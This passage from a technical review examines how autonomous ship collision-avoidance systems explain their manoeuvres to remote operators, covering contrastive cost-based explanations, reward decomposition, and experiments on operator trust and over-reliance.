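| 357° to 021° | Below 0.5 | Red | Own ship up to 008°, then the other |
| 022° to 034° | 0.5 to 1.0 | Yellow | The other |
| 035° to 060° | 1.0 to 1.9 | Green | The other |

The ring clearly shows that a 10-degree turn to starboard is not enough, because that heading is still in the red sector. But it also marks a 30-degree turn to port green and a 30-degree turn to starboard yellow, so an operator in a hurry might wrongly turn to port.

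The designer could colour headings to port red because of the COLREGs. Red would then have two meanings, "too close" and "against the rules", and the operator could not tell which applied. This matters in an emergency, when a manoeuvre the rules normally discourage may be the only way to avoid a collision. Using colour for distance and a different mark, such as hatching, for the rules would be clearer. The ring also leaves out changes of speed, although slowing down could avoid the collision without a turn.

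### Boxes around detected objects

A bounding box is a frame that the software draws around an object it has detected, in a camera picture or on a chart. It partly meets the request of the three participants who wanted to know which ships the system had taken into account. But a box shows only that the software has detected a ship, not how the software has assessed that ship. A ship the software is steering to avoid would have the same box as one it has assessed as irrelevant, unless the box changed colour with the risk.

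Like the markers in van de Merwe's detection layer, boxes can help an operator notice that the software has missed a fishing boat only if another source shows the boat. They are therefore more useful in a camera picture than on a chart that shows only the software's detections.

Even a limited camera view may change what operators do. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulator test at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, in which an operator handled an encounter both with radar alone and with an added camera picture. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre and slowed down before turning sharply. The operator said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. This is one person's experience, but it is relevant to Madsen's 2023 study, whose participants had a 120-degree view and could judge the traffic by eye. An operator with only a chart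 and radar might find a bare route even harder to interpret.

### Labels, diagrams and simulations

Madsen and three co-authors, including van de Merwe, tested a fuller display in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025). They added transparency layers with labels, diagrams and simulations, which nautical students and licensed navigators tried in a simulator. In *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), Madsen describes the layers as based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and the scenarios as based on real events. The earlier layers by van de Merwe and colleagues followed the stages of the software's processing instead.

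In the crossing encounter, a label could mark own ship as the give-way vessel, a diagram could show which headings were safe, and a simulation could play the next 15 minutes with both vessels moving.

The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT's factual questions and also asked participants how satisfied they were. Participants preferred the layers that supported Endsley's third level, projecting what will happen next. Madsen also reports better awareness at that level and better performance with the layers, and considers the system's own projection the most important information to show. This fits the earlier study, in which all seven participants asked to see how the manoeuvre would turn out, and the Berlin experiment, in which people using an autopilot did worst on questions about what came next.

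However, the layers did not improve awareness at every level, possibly because watching a simulation of the future leaves less time to look at present traffic. The researchers stress that a display has to suit the user's capacity to take in information, so a display with every useful layer would not necessarily be useful. A short label might stay on the chart, for example, while a simulation appeared only when the operator needed it.

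A simulation can also make an uncertain forecast look certain. Suppose it shows own ship turning 30 degrees to starboard and passing 0.83 miles from the other vessel. If the other vessel slows from 10 knots to 5 just as the turn begins, the distance will be only 0.11 miles, or about 210 metres. The original animation would not show this possibility. One design that Zhang and colleagues describe could help by using bars or a heatmap on the chart to show how much safety margin remains when the data are noisy. A simulation could also show the outcome for several speeds of the other vessel, though the operator would have more to watch.

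### Fewer interventions, for better or worse

The 2025 study also found a tendency toward passive decision-making. Madsen's 2024 presentation lists a similar-sounding result, that people refrained from intervening when necessary, among the favourable findings. Both results may describe the same tendency to leave the ship alone, which is good when the ship's plan is sound but dangerous when the plan is wrong.

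A made-up example shows why the number of interventions is not enough to decide between them. Suppose the software has a good plan in 90 of 100 encounters. An active operator interrupts 30 per cent of the good plans and stops 80 per cent of the bad ones, compared with 10 and 40 per cent for a passive operator.

| Operator | Good plans interrupted | Bad plans allowed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
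| Active | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Passive | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The passive operator makes about half as many errors in total but allows three times as many bad plans. If the bad plans would lead to collisions and the needless interruptions would only cause delays of a few minutes, the active operator is much safer. If sudden interventions often confuse nearby ships, the difference is smaller. Researchers testing a display therefore have to report allowed bad plans and needless interruptions separately. They also have to include seriously wrong plans, because the weaker routes in the 2023 study would not have caused a collision even if every participant had accepted them.

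Operators also need a practical way to act on their doubts. Saghafian and colleagues argue that transparency helps people understand a system, but that oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene. In 2023, Madsen and colleagues similarly concluded that alternative manoeuvres should be easy to carry out. If entering another plan would take a minute, an operator may accept one they dislike for lack of time.

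### When the ship does what the navigator would do

Van de Merwe has also found that navigators trust collision-avoidance software if it behaves as they would. This is a reason to make the software imitate a good navigator. If an operator would turn 30 degrees to starboard and the ship begins that turn, the operator can predict the rest of the manoeuvre without reading an explanation, and will more easily notice if the ship stops turning too soon.

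But familiar behaviour is not necessarily correct, and the seven students' ratings suggest that people can confuse the two. The students rated the same system on the same scenarios, yet their accuracy scores ranged from 20 to 88. Those who found its reasoning easier to understand also tended to rate it as more accurate (correlation 0.89). In interviews, they said they had understood the suggestions by looking at the traffic and consulting the COLREGs, so their sense of understanding may have come largely from working out their own reasons. This evidence is weak because there were only seven students, and those who liked the system may have given it high scores on every question.

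Navigators also differ from one another. Maritime Professional's *Tech Talk* describes simulator trials by the software company Robosys Automation and the Australian Maritime College, in which participants tried to tell courses set by people from courses set by the company's software. The courses set by people varied a little because those people had different reaction times and appetites for risk. Software that behaves as one operator would may therefore surprise another. Even if nobody can tell its courses from a person's, the software may have copied people's mistakes as well as their skill.

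Madsen's presentation includes two manoeuvres that depart from what the COLREGs normally require in a crossing. In one, a vessel gives way to a ship on its port side. In the other, a vessel speeds up to pass ahead of a ship on its starboard side. Navigators who know a ferry route may find either manoeuvre sensible and familiar, but a visiting ship's officer would expect the opposite.

Following the rules does not guarantee predictable behaviour either. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, ran simulations in which a collision-avoidance algorithm acted differently depending on its settings, and warned that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic. An operator supervising ships with different settings could learn what to expect from one and wrongly expect the same from another.

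Agreement between operator and software is better evidence that a manoeuvre is right when each decides separately. Suppose there are two possible manoeuvres, and the operator and the software each choose the right one nine times out of ten. If their errors are unrelated, they are right about 99 per cent of the time when they agree. A display could use this by asking the operator to choose a manoeuvre before it shows the software's plan, at least when there is time. The benefit disappears if the operator has already seen the plan, or if both rely on the same faulty measurement of the other vessel's speed.

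## Explaining a manoeuvre by comparing it with another

An operator who would have turned to port, but sees that the ship plans to turn to starboard, wants to know why it chose starboard instead of port. With the displays described so far, the operator has to work this out from the planned route, the traffic and the rule in force. Jose and colleagues built a display that answers the question directly with a contrastive explanation, which explains a choice by comparing it with an alternative. They chose this form because social science research indicates that people who want a complex event explained typically ask why it happened instead of something else. Researchers call the actual choice the fact and the alternative the foil.

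### From a list of costs to one sentence

The planner adds up the costs f into a total φ for each path, then chooses the path with the lowest total, τ\*. The explanation uses these same costs, so nobody has to guess afterwards which factors the software took into account.

Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro describe the planner in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. The basic version combines 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine settings, from normal speed to full reverse, to give 52 candidate manoeuvres. The planner simulates where each would take the ship and calculates a penalty score for it.

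After the planner has chosen, the software selects the foils. One is always the original route at the original speed. The other has a characteristic that a navigator would recognise, such as a turn to port, a lower speed, or a course closer to the original route. The software collects all the candidates with that characteristic in a set T_alt and takes the cheapest:

τ_alt = argmin φ(S, τ), over all τ in T_alt

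The explanation therefore compares the chosen path with the best available port turn, which is fairer than comparing it with an absurd one. But the port turn that the planner ranks best may not be the one the operator had in mind.

The software then compares the chosen path with each foil τ′, one cost at a time, and keeps only the terms on which the chosen path is cheaper:

F_exp = { f in F : f(S, τ\*) < f(S, τ′) }

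From these it picks the term with the largest saving:

f_exp = argmin [ f(S, τ\*) − f(S, τ′) ], over all f in F_exp

The differences are all negative, so the smallest is the largest saving.

A saving of 54 units of collision cost would mean little to a navigator, so the software also records a more familiar measure for each term. It records the closest point of approach (CPA) for collision risk, the rule number for rule compliance, and the change in degrees or speed for departures from the planned course or speed. The software puts the measure for the winning term into a ready-made sentence.

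The operator needs the explanation before the ship starts to turn, so the software simulates the encounter five seconds ahead, runs the planner on the result, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the original course or speed. It then explains that future decision. The software stops if it reaches a time limit first, because traffic predictions become less reliable further ahead.

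A map on the screen shows the proposed path in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red. A table beside it gives the course and speed for all three, with the reasons in tinted boxes underneath. Another table lists the system's data on the other vessels.

### Starboard or port in the crossing encounter

In the crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn to starboard takes the ship behind the other vessel, and a 30-degree turn to port takes it ahead of the other vessel at nearly twice the distance. The costs below are invented to illustrate the method, but the distances come from the earlier calculation. The table omits the speed terms because all three paths keep the same speed.

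| Term | Hold course | Turn 30° to starboard | Turn 30° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| COLREGs compliance | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Departure from planned course | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Change from previous course | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total cost** | **90** | **14** | **41** |
| CPA (nautical miles) | 0.36 | 0.83 | 1.62 |

The planner chooses the turn to starboard. Compared with holding course, the turn lowers the penalty for collision risk by 54 and the penalty for rule compliance by 30. Because the collision risk penalty falls more, the explanation gives the passing distance, which is 0.83 miles with the turn and 0.36 miles if the ship holds course.

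Compared with the turn to port, the chosen path has a penalty 30 lower for rule compliance and 3 lower for departure from the planned course, but 6 higher for collision risk. The explanation therefore cites Rule 15 of the COLREGs, which covers crossing vessels. It omits that the port turn would pass 1.62 miles away. Even a longer explanation with every term in F_exp would omit this, because F_exp contains only the chosen path's advantages.

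The omission does little harm here because Rule 15 is a good reason to turn to starboard, and the port turn's extra passing distance depends on the other vessel's speed. If that vessel were making 12 knots instead of 10, both turns would pass it at about 1.04 miles.

### What a single reason gains and hides

Naming one term gives the operator little to read and limits the explanation to the difference that decided the choice. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter such explanations can be, using software agents that choose actions from a tree of goals and conditions. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations varied widely in length. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation no longer grew with it. An explanation therefore need not get longer when the planner has more objectives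 or the strait has more vessels.

Winikoff also asked 104 people to judge a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone from written scenarios. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones, but neither group trusted them significantly more than people who were given no explanation. Readers preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios and the full version in two others. One contrastive explanation that did poorly covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suspects few readers had expected a toss. The explanation also left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which readers may have wanted to know. Similarly, an operator who had considered slowing down would gain little from an explanation of why the ship did not turn to port.

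Selectivity is more dangerous when the plan is bad. Suppose the engineers have given collision risk too little weight, and the planner turns only 15 degrees to starboard in the crossing encounter. Own ship would pass behind the other vessel at 0.24 miles, or about 450 metres, which is closer than if it had done nothing. These are the explanations the operator could get:

| Foil | Likely reason given | What the reason leaves out |
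|---|---|---|
| Hold course | Complies with Rule 15 | 0.24 miles instead of 0.36 |
| Turn 30° to port | Complies with Rule 15 | 0.24 miles instead of 1.62 |
| Turn 30° to starboard | Stays closer to the planned course | 0.24 miles instead of 0.83 |

Every reason in the table is true, but none reveals the problem. An operator could still find it by estimating the distance on the map, though a persuasive reason might make that check seem unnecessary.

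The explanation also depends on thresholds inside the cost terms. In Johansen and colleagues' planner, the collision risk at a future time t, when the vessels are a distance d apart, is

R = (1 / |t − t₀|^p) · (d_safe / d)^q if d ≤ d_safe, and 0 otherwise

where t₀ is the present time. Typical values are q = 4 and p = 1, so halving the distance makes the risk 16 times as large. The planner multiplies this by the square of the relative speed, because a faster collision does more damage. Beyond d_safe the risk is zero, and extra distance has no value to the planner. If both turns passed outside d_safe, the distance would be missing from the explanation because it had played no part in the choice.

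The planner applies the rule penalty only if the other vessel comes closer than a distance that the engineers set for this penalty. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, own ship turned to port although several vessels were crossing from starboard, because it would stay far enough away from them to avoid the penalty.

The same could happen in the crossing encounter. If the engineers set that distance at 1.5 miles, own ship would never come close enough on the port turn to incur the penalty. The turn's illustrative cost would drop from 41 to 11, below the starboard turn's 14. The explanation would then be that own ship passes at 1.62 miles instead of 0.83, with no mention of Rule 15. An operator could receive a convincing reason for either turn, depending on a setting that the display doesn't show.

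One remedy is to show the losses as well. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a chart that compares two actions on every objective, with a bar for each gain or loss. For the 15-degree turn, it would show a gain on rule compliance beside a loss on collision risk. The operator would have more to read, since the planner has seven terms. A compromise would be to name only the chosen path's largest gain and largest loss. This would take two short sentences and would reveal the close pass in all three comparisons.

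This kind of explanation is also harder when several vessels are involved. Jose and colleagues assume that the total cost is a plain sum, but Johansen and colleagues' original formula counts only the worst moment with the most hazardous vessel, then adds terms for course, speed and grounding. Under that formula, an explanation based on collision risk would concern only one vessel, and the operator would need to know which.

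### Four officers and sixteen proposals

Jose and colleagues tried the display with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, certificates for senior deck officers. After an introduction to contrastive explanations, each watched four videos of simulated traffic and accepted or declined the manoeuvre the system proposed. A session took 30 to 45 minutes.

Two of the scenarios had one other vessel, either meeting own ship head-on or crossing its path. The remaining two had two other vessels each. In one, both came from ahead. In the other, own ship had to give way to one crossing vessel and hold its course for another, a conflict of duties that van de Merwe's traffic situations had left out. For each scenario, the researchers picked an alternative they thought a seafarer would likely consider.

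The four officers each considered four proposals and accepted 12 of the 16. All four accepted the first two, only one accepted the third, in which two vessels approached head-on, and three accepted the last. The officer who accepted the third said the alternative had made the proposal easier to accept.

The three officers who declined the third proposal wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose an alternative that broke one of the COLREGs. Ships sometimes agree by radio to pass in an unusual way, and an officer may think this safer than a manoeuvre that the others have to interpret. The planner could not propose this because none of its cost terms covers an agreement. A better explanation of its choice would probably not have changed the officers' minds, since they wanted a different option.

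The officers' choices also did not show what they thought of the manoeuvre, because they could only accept the proposal or take control, even if they wanted to make a radio call before deciding. A third answer, such as "wait while I call them", would have distinguished doubts about the manoeuvre from a wish to coordinate it.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals, but this does not establish whether the explanations improved their decisions, because no officer judged the same traffic without explanations. The study also did not include deliberately faulty proposals, which could have helped reveal whether officers were approving proposals without reading them.

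Afterwards, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant uncertain or neutral.

| Question | Response |
|---|---|
| Usefulness for supervision | Generally positive |
| Usefulness for understanding the system's reasoning | Positive |
| Usefulness of having an alternative manoeuvre | Positive |
| Whether the information was enough for a decision | Uncertain |
| Effect on the ability to react quickly | Signs of extra workload |
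| Overall preference for contrastive explanations | Generally positive |

Jose and colleagues conclude that the ratings suggest the explanations helped officers understand the system's objectives and the alternatives were useful. Their third question, whether officers could better decide what to accept, remains open. The evidence on understanding is limited because the officers rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. Jose and colleagues also warn of a novelty effect, in which people like something partly because it is new.

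The simulation was simpler than real conditions at sea. The system knew the exact position of every vessel, the other vessels moved in straight lines and took no avoiding action, the water was calm, and there was no land to avoid. The officers could pause and rewind the video, though the researchers reminded them that time would be short in reality. The study can therefore show whether officers find such explanations understandable and worth having, but not whether they could use them in a real encounter.

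Own ship was an agile eight-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots. One officer thought that comparisons would be more valuable on a large ship, whose slow response makes a poor choice harder to correct. The operator would also have less chance to try a manoeuvre and then change it, so the comparison would have to come early.

### Explanations on request

The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. One "didn't pay much attention" to them in the first scenario, because the path on the map was clear enough. Another expected them to shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest that the display could normally show only the planned path and basic information, and give reasons when the operator asks for them.

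Asking for a comparison would also let the operator choose the alternative manoeuvre, which three of the four officers wanted to do. One suggested that the system offer an alternative first and let the operator replace it. Participants also wanted alternatives that differed in closest point of approach (CPA) and time to CPA (TCPA). One saw no need for alternatives with a lower speed, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. In the crossing encounter, however, a ship that slowed to 6 knots would pass at 0.97 miles, farther away than if it turned 30 degrees to starboard, so an operator who never asks about speed could miss a reasonable option.

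An explanation on request, like an optional transparency layer, does not help an operator who finds a bad plan, such as the 15-degree turn, plausible. The software could offer a comparison unprompted when the two best paths have nearly the same score, because small changes in the weights or the data could then reverse the choice. This would miss cases in which the software scores a bad path well ahead of the others.

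Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the content and timing of explanations to the operator's workload and attention, as estimated by sensors or other measures. A busy operator might get only the planned path and the passing distance, and a less busy one the comparison as well. This could reduce overload, but an operator wrongly judged to be busy would not get reasons they had time for, and operators would have another automatic system to understand.

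### Asking in ordinary language

Because the officers doubted whether they had enough information, Jose and colleagues suggest a conversational interface that would let the operator ask about a manoeuvre in ordinary language. *MIRIAM* (2018) describes an earlier prototype for unmanned vehicles that combined a chatbot with the control display, so that the operator could ask about events during a mission.

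In shipping, researchers have tested the idea mainly for conversations with other ships. *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to answer questions from nearby vessels and shore stations about an autonomous ship's status, decisions and intentions. This would spare remote operators some radio calls. In a ship simulator, people found the system less trustworthy than a human officer. Its speech lacked natural intonation, it seemed unable to cooperate, and some answers were wrong because it had no connection to the software steering the ship.

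For a supervisor, the most serious of these faults is the missing connection between the explanation and the planner's decision. A language model can use general knowledge of the COLREGs to give a sensible reason for almost any turn. If the planner chose a port turn because the rule penalty did not apply, and the model gave a different reason, the operator would be judging reasoning the planner never used.

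The method of Jose and colleagues could prevent this by limiting what the language model does. When the operator asks "why not go to port?", the model would only identify the characteristic, a port turn. The planner would find the lowest-cost port turn, compare its costs and fill in the ready-made sentence, so the answer would come from the actual costs. The operator could then ask "what if we slow down?" or "how close would that be?". The answer to the second question would include the distance that the single reason omits, but the operator would still have to think of asking, and spoken questions take time.

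Conversation between ships could also help with what the three officers wanted in the third trial. SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) reports on trials near Plymouth and Portsmouth in which Marine AI is developing language models to let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships as a human operator would. If such a vessel agreed with another ship on an unusual way of passing, the planner would have to include the agreement in its costs, or it would keep treating the agreed manoeuvre as a violation. The remote operator would also need to know the terms of the agreement.

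### When the costs cannot be separated

Jose and colleagues' method needs a planner whose total divides into terms that a person can understand. Some collision-avoidance systems instead use a neural network that learns by trial and error in simulations. It receives rewards for good results during training and learns to choose actions with a high expected reward. If the reward is a single number, the trained network may prefer starboard to port without any record of how much of that preference comes from distance and how much from the rules, which leaves no separate terms to compare.

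Engineers can avoid this by splitting the reward into types before training begins. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes networks that learn a separate value for each type of reward. A display can show these values as a row of bars for each action. In two user studies, Septon, Huber and colleagues found that this kind of breakdown helped participants identify a system's priorities (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022).

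Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built a network for ships that learns such separate values. One part estimates the value of an action for reaching the next waypoint, and another estimates its value for avoiding each nearby ship i:

Q(s, a) = Q_wp(s, a) + Σ Q_i(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a the rudder angle. To interpret an action, they compare each part with its value if the rudder were straight:

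p = Q_part(s, a) − Q_part(s, 0)

This explanation is also contrastive, because it always compares the ship's manoeuvre with steering straight on. In one simulated encounter, the ship turned right after 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance value rose. At 750 seconds it turned left, the waypoint value rose and the collision-avoidance value fell, which suggests that the ship was returning to its route even though this was slightly more dangerous.

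However, the explanation of the crossing encounter could not include Rule 15, because separating the reward shows the operator only the reasons that engineers built into it. The network's reward covers progress to the waypoint and intrusions into a protected area around the ship, but has no separate term for the COLREGs. The protected area extends twice as far to starboard as to port, which may encourage some of the behaviour the rules require, but the explanation would show this only as danger from a particular ship.

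Yoshioka and Hashimoto also warn that the values may not reflect what determined the network's choice. They tested a second measure, based on the network's attention to each ship, and its trend differed from the first between 200 and 500 seconds in the same encounter. An operator who saw both would not know which to believe. An additive planner avoids this problem because the costs in the explanation are the ones that determined the choice.

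Researchers can study an existing network from outside, even if its reward was never separated. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, did this for a network that docks a ship. They trained a simpler model to imitate the network and used it to search for a similar situation in which the action would change. They then ran the network on that situation to get its actual response. The average search took 0.036 seconds, fast enough for live use.

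The result describes how a specific change in the situation would have changed the action. For the crossing encounter, an explanation might be that own ship would have held its course if the other vessel had been two miles farther east. That could help an operator check whether the network is responding to the right vessel, but it does not compare turning to starboard with turning to port in the present traffic. Unless engineers add suitable limits, the search can also return physically impossible situations.

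Some other explanations come from the imitation alone, without a final check against the network. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) reports that the imitation and the docking network behaved very similarly in many runs, but differed most clearly when the network failed. These explanations would therefore be least reliable during failures, when a supervisor most needs them.

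An engineer could also leave the network unexplained and score its path with a separate cost function like the one Jose and colleagues use. The operator could then compare the network's starboard turn with a port turn on distance, rule compliance and delay. This would provide a useful second assessment of the manoeuvre, but it would explain only the score. The network might have selected the same turn based on quite different factors.

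## When explanations do not improve the operator's judgement

The 34 navigators understood the software better with fuller displays, but they did not have to decide when to overrule it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested that decision with a simple kind of transparency, a percentage confidence rating for a decision aid's advice. They describe the aid as imperfect but "highly reliable". The rating made no clear difference to how often people followed the advice or how safely they steered.

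### A confidence figure beside the advice

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives the experiment's full design and adds new analyses. Working online, 56 psychology students each steered a ship through 40 encounters with one other vessel. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, the aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. It gave each turn a penalty for passing too close, for leaving the route and for breaking the COLREGs, then recommended the turn with the lower total, much as the planner in Jose and colleagues' study does. The student had eight seconds to respond and could turn 15 or 30 degrees either way. Students received a score after every encounter.

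The aid was right in 24 of the 32 encounters that required a turn and in all eight that did not. Its overall accuracy was therefore 80 per cent, which is low for an aid described as "highly reliable". The researchers put the errors in the harder encounters, where a left and a right turn would lead to similar passing distances. Half of the students saw the confidence figure, which was lower when the encounter was harder.

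| Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | How often students followed the advice (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The researchers expected the figure to increase trust, improve the students' use of the advice and make their manoeuvres safer, but it did none of these. Students who saw the figure followed 75 per cent of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72 per cent for those who did not. Their average trust was 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

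For a remote operator, the most important result is how often people followed wrong advice. Students with the figure did so 61 per cent of the time, and students without it 51 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about 8 points lower to 26 points higher with the figure, so the experiment does not show that the figure made people more likely to follow wrong advice, but there is also no sign that it helped them catch errors.

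The confidence figure tested here was rather poor. It varied only between 65 and 80 per cent, while the share of correct advice varied from 58 to 100 per cent. A student who saw 76 per cent could not know that advice with that figure was always right. The safety results are also puzzling, because when the advice was wrong, students who followed it passed the other vessel at a greater distance (56 to 58 pixels on average) than students who rejected it (about 21). The two rows of results may have been swapped, or the "wrong" turn may have been worse for the route or the rules but not for the passing distance.

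### Following advice and judging it

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Calibrated trust means avoiding both. Pharmer and colleagues wanted students to follow the aid about as often as it was right, but that is not enough. If an aid is right 75 per cent of the time, someone who follows a random 75 per cent of its advice will choose correctly only 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they followed all of it.

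The students did a little better than chance. Based on the published rates, those who saw the confidence figure made the better choice in about 67 per cent of the encounters that required a turn, compared with 68 per cent for those who did not. Both groups would have done better by always following the system's recommendations, since about six in ten of those they rejected were right. A ship's operator should not conclude that always following recommendations is safest, because one collision can do more harm than many needless interventions.

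An explanation before the task may work better than a figure during it. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the aid took the COLREGs into account. These students followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in a 2020 experiment with an aid that ignored the rules. This agrees with Endsley's view that explanations help build a mental model in calmer periods. However, the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions, so the improvement may not come from the explanation. They also report the rate at which the earlier students accepted advice to turn left inconsistently, as both 48 and 63 per cent. The students who received the explanation still followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice (72 per cent).

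### Reasons that make people agree

A percentage explains little, so the aid's reasons might help more. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested both in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, bars on the screen showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had counted, such as rain on the route. Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 60 and 90 per cent, and the labels were accurate.

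When the screen showed the aid's reasons, students accepted 91 per cent of the right advice, compared with 86 per cent without them. They also decided about a second faster and found the work slightly easier. But they rejected wrong advice about as often with the reasons (73 per cent) as without them (72 per cent).

In principle, the students could have seen the aid's mistakes. If it had overlooked the rain, the map showed rain but the bars had no symbol for it. Similarly, a fishing boat may appear on the radar without a marker from the software. But showing the students what the aid had counted did not help them notice more of the omissions.

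The confidence labels changed how readily students agreed with the aid, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. When advice was labelled somewhat confident, they rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 64 per cent when it was labelled highly confident. But they also accepted less of the right advice, 87 per cent instead of 91.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told people beforehand whether their aid was highly reliable or less reliable. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the highly reliable one, perhaps because they no longer looked closely at its reasons. Software that steers a ship will presumably have to be more reliable than any of these aids, so its operators are likely to be in the same position as the people who used the highly reliable aid.

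### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Students who have just learned a task may use information differently from professionals. The experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* avoided this problem by putting licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

In the first two experiments, the automation ran individual parts of the plant, for example by regulating a temperature or shutting something down at a critical limit. The researchers showed this activity next to the part concerned and on additional displays. In the second experiment, they added spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with the transparent displays responded faster to faults, detected more abnormal changes and reported less workload. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, when the messages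 stated what had failed and why.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes the third experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures to take the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Two extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, the actions to come and what the automation had already done. They did not improve situation awareness, workload or task success. Operators who had them detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant and checked information less.

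Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. An operator in a remote operation centre could similarly study the software's plan and miss a change in the traffic. If separate displays were the problem, designers could solve it by drawing the plan on the chart or radar picture the operator already uses, as van de Merwe's layers do. But if supervising a whole procedure takes too much attention, moving the plan there will not be enough.

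We cannot tell from the third experiment which it was, because it differed from the first two in several ways. The operators were new to automation that controlled the whole plant, and the researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. There may also have been little for the extra displays to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for times when operators were out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. They examined these cases and concluded that the deterioration they had expected was absent.

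### Sixty-six answers about an assistant that was never wrong

Few of these participants were seafarers. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people connected with the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

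Respondents imagined they were the captain, called late to the bridge. They looked at pictures of an encounter and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the pictures again with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced that decision. The first encounter was straightforward, but the second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby.

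Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two encounters (p = 0.936). The paper also reports 0.936 as the trust questionnaire's internal consistency in the second encounter, so one of the figures may be a copying error, but the pattern of answers was similar in both encounters. Respondents typically answered "somewhat disagree" when asked whether they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant.

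Most respondents had no reason to change anything, because the assistant was always right and their own assessments generally were too, so their consistency was not a sign of stubbornness. Whether trust is calibrated becomes clear when the operator and the assistant disagree. The survey included no wrong advice, so it cannot show whether these seafarers would have noticed an error. Their steady trust was appropriate here, but it would have been alarming if the assistant had made a serious mistake in the second encounter.

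### The skills seafarers expect to lose

The respondents' comments are more informative about over-reliance than their ratings. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Another expected that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". Others pointed out that the advice would be wrong if a sensor failed, or if someone jammed or falsified the satellite position.

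Bainbridge's argument about automation concerned experienced people whose skills fade. These seafarers also worry about beginners who never acquire the skills. Explanations would help such operators less, because an operator has to check a reason against their own knowledge. If the software turns the ship 15 degrees to starboard in the crossing encounter and cites Rule 15, a practised navigator may object that the turn is too small, while someone who has only ever approved such turns may accept it because the rule is correct and the turn is in the right direction.

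The comments describe what seafarers expect, and the survey did not measure any loss of skill. Some respondents expected the opposite, that an assistant would give young officers confidence. The effect may depend largely on when officers see the assistant's answer. Officers who have to assess the traffic first, as in the survey, get practice and feedback, but they can skip the assessment if they see the answer first.

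### How trust changes during an encounter

The Antwerp respondents rated their trust after each encounter, so a brief loss of trust during it could have gone unnoticed. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust through the stages of an encounter. Its 26 participants, with varied experience at sea, watched an autonomous ship deal with a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust grew gradually while the ship sailed normally, fell sharply when it chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end.

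The early growth in trust is not well founded, since an hour of steady steering shows almost nothing about how the software avoids collisions. The drop may be healthy if it makes the operator pay attention when a mistake would matter most. But if trust drops just as much for a good manoeuvre as for a bad one, the operator will take over needlessly.

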